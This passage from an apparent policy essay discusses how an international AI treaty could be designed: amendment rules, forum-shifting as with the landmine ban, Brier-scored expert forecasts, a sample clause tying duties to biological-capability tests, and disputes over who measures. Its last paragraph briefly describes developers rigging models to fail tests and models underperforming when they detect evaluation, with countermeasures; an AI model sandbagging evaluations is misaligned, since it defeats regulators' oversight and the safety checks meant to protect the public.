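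Scher and colleagues chose the opposite default. The head of their treaty's technical body could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless a council on which the United States and China each have a veto approved it. This allows a quick response to a surprise, but either country could restore the old threshold by refusing to approve the change.

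Tacit acceptance has two other weaknesses. A government that objects in time is usually not bound by the amendment, even if the amendment takes effect for everyone else. And the period for objecting starts only after governments have adopted the amendment, so opponents can focus on delaying or blocking adoption. In October 2025, opponents of a charge on ships' carbon emissions won a vote to postpone the decision on adopting it by a year.

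### Moving to another forum

Governments blocked by a veto can negotiate in another forum. CCW members finally tightened the landmine rules in May 1996 but did not ban the weapon. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited every country that wanted a ban to return to Ottawa and sign one by the end of 1997. Negotiators finished the text in Oslo under rules that allowed them to adopt it by a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for exceptions, did not get them and stayed out. In December, 122 governments signed. States that thought the existing law was enough could not block the treaty by refusing to join.

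The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan have never joined the 1997 landmine treaty. Goose credits that treaty and the 2008 ban on cluster munitions with saving hundreds of thousands of lives. This is a campaigner's estimate, but the landmine treaty did lead many members to destroy their stocks. The absence of those five countries became a more serious problem after Russia invaded Ukraine. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they would leave the landmine treaty, citing the threat from Russia.

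The countries that wanted a protocol on autonomous weapons in November 2026 could do the same. The drawback would be greater for frontier AI, because most of the leading developers are American or Chinese, and a treaty without those two countries would regulate few of the models it was meant for. Its members could still use trade to put pressure on outsiders, as members of the ozone treaty did. Scholefield and colleagues describe a proposal to certify countries that meet safety standards and restrict trade in AI products with the rest. That would work only if the members' markets were large enough that American and Chinese companies would not want to lose access to them.

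### Forecasts that experts can be scored on

No treaty can avoid forecasts entirely, because officials must decide how many inspectors to train and how large a buffer to leave below a trigger. If governments do not approve an assessment body's text, as with the UN's AI panel, delegates cannot weaken its forecasts word by word. But the panel's long-term forecasts had no dates or probabilities, so nobody can check how accurate they were.

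Weather forecasters have long used a simple measure called the Brier score:

score = (p − o)²

Here *p* is the probability the forecaster gave, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose one expert gives an 80% chance that a model will pass a hacking test by the end of 2027, and another gives 20%. If a model passes, the first expert scores 0.04 and the second scores 0.64. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 every time. One question proves little, but an average over fifty would show whose forecasts deserve more weight. The measure also rewards honesty, because forecasters get the best score on average by giving the probability they really believe.

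Scoring experts' forecasts is most useful for questions that events will settle within a year or two. It doesn't resolve Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that there are no past cases for calibrating forecasts of an unprecedented catastrophe. A warning can also look wrong because governments acted on it, so experts should forecast what models will be able to do, or what will happen if no new rule takes effect. An expert who badly wants to secure or stop a treaty may not mind a poor score, so experts should publish their employers, investments and funders next to their forecasts. These disclosures wouldn't disqualify anyone, but they would let readers check whether experts with a stake in AI companies tended to err in the same direction.

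Members who disagree with the majority could also write down in advance what evidence would change their minds. For example, a dissenter might agree to accept that AI helps novices make weapons if two independent trials showed that it doubled their success rate. DuPont's promise to act on "credible" evidence would have been much more useful if the company had been this specific. The other members should first check that the proposed trials could detect a real harm.

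A government delegation that calls a rule premature could likewise be asked for the probability that the capability will arrive within five years. If it declines, the other delegations will know that it has objected without offering a forecast.

### A sample clause for an AI treaty

A clause on biological weapons could combine several of these designs. The numbers would be open to negotiation.

1. *Trigger.* Before the release of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, the Measuring Body shall give it the written test in Annex A. Paragraph 2 applies to every model that passes, unless a laboratory trial shows with 95% confidence that the model less than doubles the rate at which novices complete the tasks in Annex B.
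2. *Duty.* Parties shall not allow anyone to publish the weights of such a model, or to offer access to it without safeguards that the Measuring Body has tested and accepted.
3. *Measuring Body.* The parties' AI safety institutes shall nominate its experts, who serve as individuals and disclose their interests. It shall publish its results and any dissent. No party may amend them.
4. *Default.* If the developer refuses access, or the Measuring Body has not reported within 60 days, paragraph 2 applies until it reports. The Measuring Body may revise the annexes and the number of operations. A revision takes effect after six months unless more than one-third of the parties object.
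5. *Review.* The parties shall review this article by 1 March 2029 and every two years afterwards. It stays in force unless two-thirds of them vote to change it.

Scholefield and colleagues cite the researcher Luca Righetti's point that failing a test of dangerous knowledge is better evidence that a model is safe than passing is evidence that it is dangerous. The trigger therefore has two steps. The written test quickly clears weak models, and the trial lets developers of strong models show that those models are harmless.

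Suppose a government believes that AI will not help novices make weapons for another twenty years. It can still sign a treaty whose duty applies only to models that pass a capability test, because it expects its companies to take the test and carry on. If it refuses, it must have another reason, such as the cost or the inspections, which the other governments can negotiate. But Anthropic's models already pass most quick biology tests, so the duty might apply to the leading models from the first day. The government would then want a harder test, and the dispute about timelines would continue as a dispute about the pass mark.

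The clause doesn't define AI, an agent or a frontier model, so nobody can delay it by disputing those definitions. But it does depend on counting operations. A developer might stay under 10^25 operations by training a small model on the answers of a large one, and the parties would argue about whether to add the two models' operations together. The Measuring Body could lower the threshold, and opponents would need a third of the parties to stop it.

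Under most rules, missing evidence helps whoever wants to delay. A treaty can instead keep safeguards in place until a trial has tested whether they are needed, which gives a developer who thinks they are unnecessary a reason to pay for a good trial. This may be unfair to the developer of a harmless model, who would bear the cost until the trial ended. Governments that consider this too strict could let the safeguards lapse after a year without a finding of danger, but developers would then have a reason to slow the testing down again.

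### Who measures, and with which tests

If governments accepted such a clause, they would next argue about the measurements. That would be progress, because the model would already exist and a second laboratory could repeat the test. But disputes over measurements would also give opponents new ways to cause delay.

Companies could run the tests because they know their models best, but Williams and Freund warn that a company that reports on itself is "grading its own homework". Government institutes are more independent, though a government may also want to protect its national champion. Under the treaty Scher and colleagues propose, an American and a Chinese inspector would both have to approve each large training run that was still allowed. Each country could trust its own inspector, but either inspector could stop any run, which would again give each country a veto. An international body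 would avoid this, but companies would have to show it their most valuable secrets. Drug companies feared having to do the same for biological weapons inspectors in 2001.

The choice of tasks could decide the result before anyone tests a model. Let *a* be the share of novices who succeed without AI and *b* the share who succeed with it. To show with 95% confidence that *b* is less than twice *a*, and to have an 80% chance of managing it, a trial needs roughly this many people in each group:

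n ≈ 6.2 × [b(1 − b) + 4a(1 − a)] ÷ (2a − b)²

If the model makes no difference and 5% of novices succeed either way, a trial needs almost 600 people in each group. The trial that found no significant benefit from mid-2025 models had 153 people in total. About 125 people per group would be enough with easier tasks that 20% of novices complete, but results on easier tasks are weaker evidence about making a weapon. Governments could therefore make respectable scientific arguments for the hard tasks if they wanted to keep the safeguards in place, or for the easy ones if they wanted them lifted.

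Results also depend on how hard the testers try. A model may fail with one prompt and succeed with another, or improve when someone gives it better tools. Scholefield and colleagues quote the British safety institute's warning that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. A developer could dispute an unwelcome result on these grounds for months, so the sample clause keeps the duty in force during the dispute.

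Developers could also cheat by training a model to give wrong answers to questions that resemble the written test, then restoring its knowledge after release. Some models may also perform below their ability when they detect a test. The Measuring Body could keep its questions secret, retrain a copy of the model to bring out hidden knowledge, and check that the version on sale is the one it tested. This requires access to the weights, so a developer that refuses it should not get the benefit of the doubt. Finke warns that others may try to keep a limit in place after AI has become safe. For example, a company that has fallen behind might prefer a test that keeps its competitors' best models off the market.
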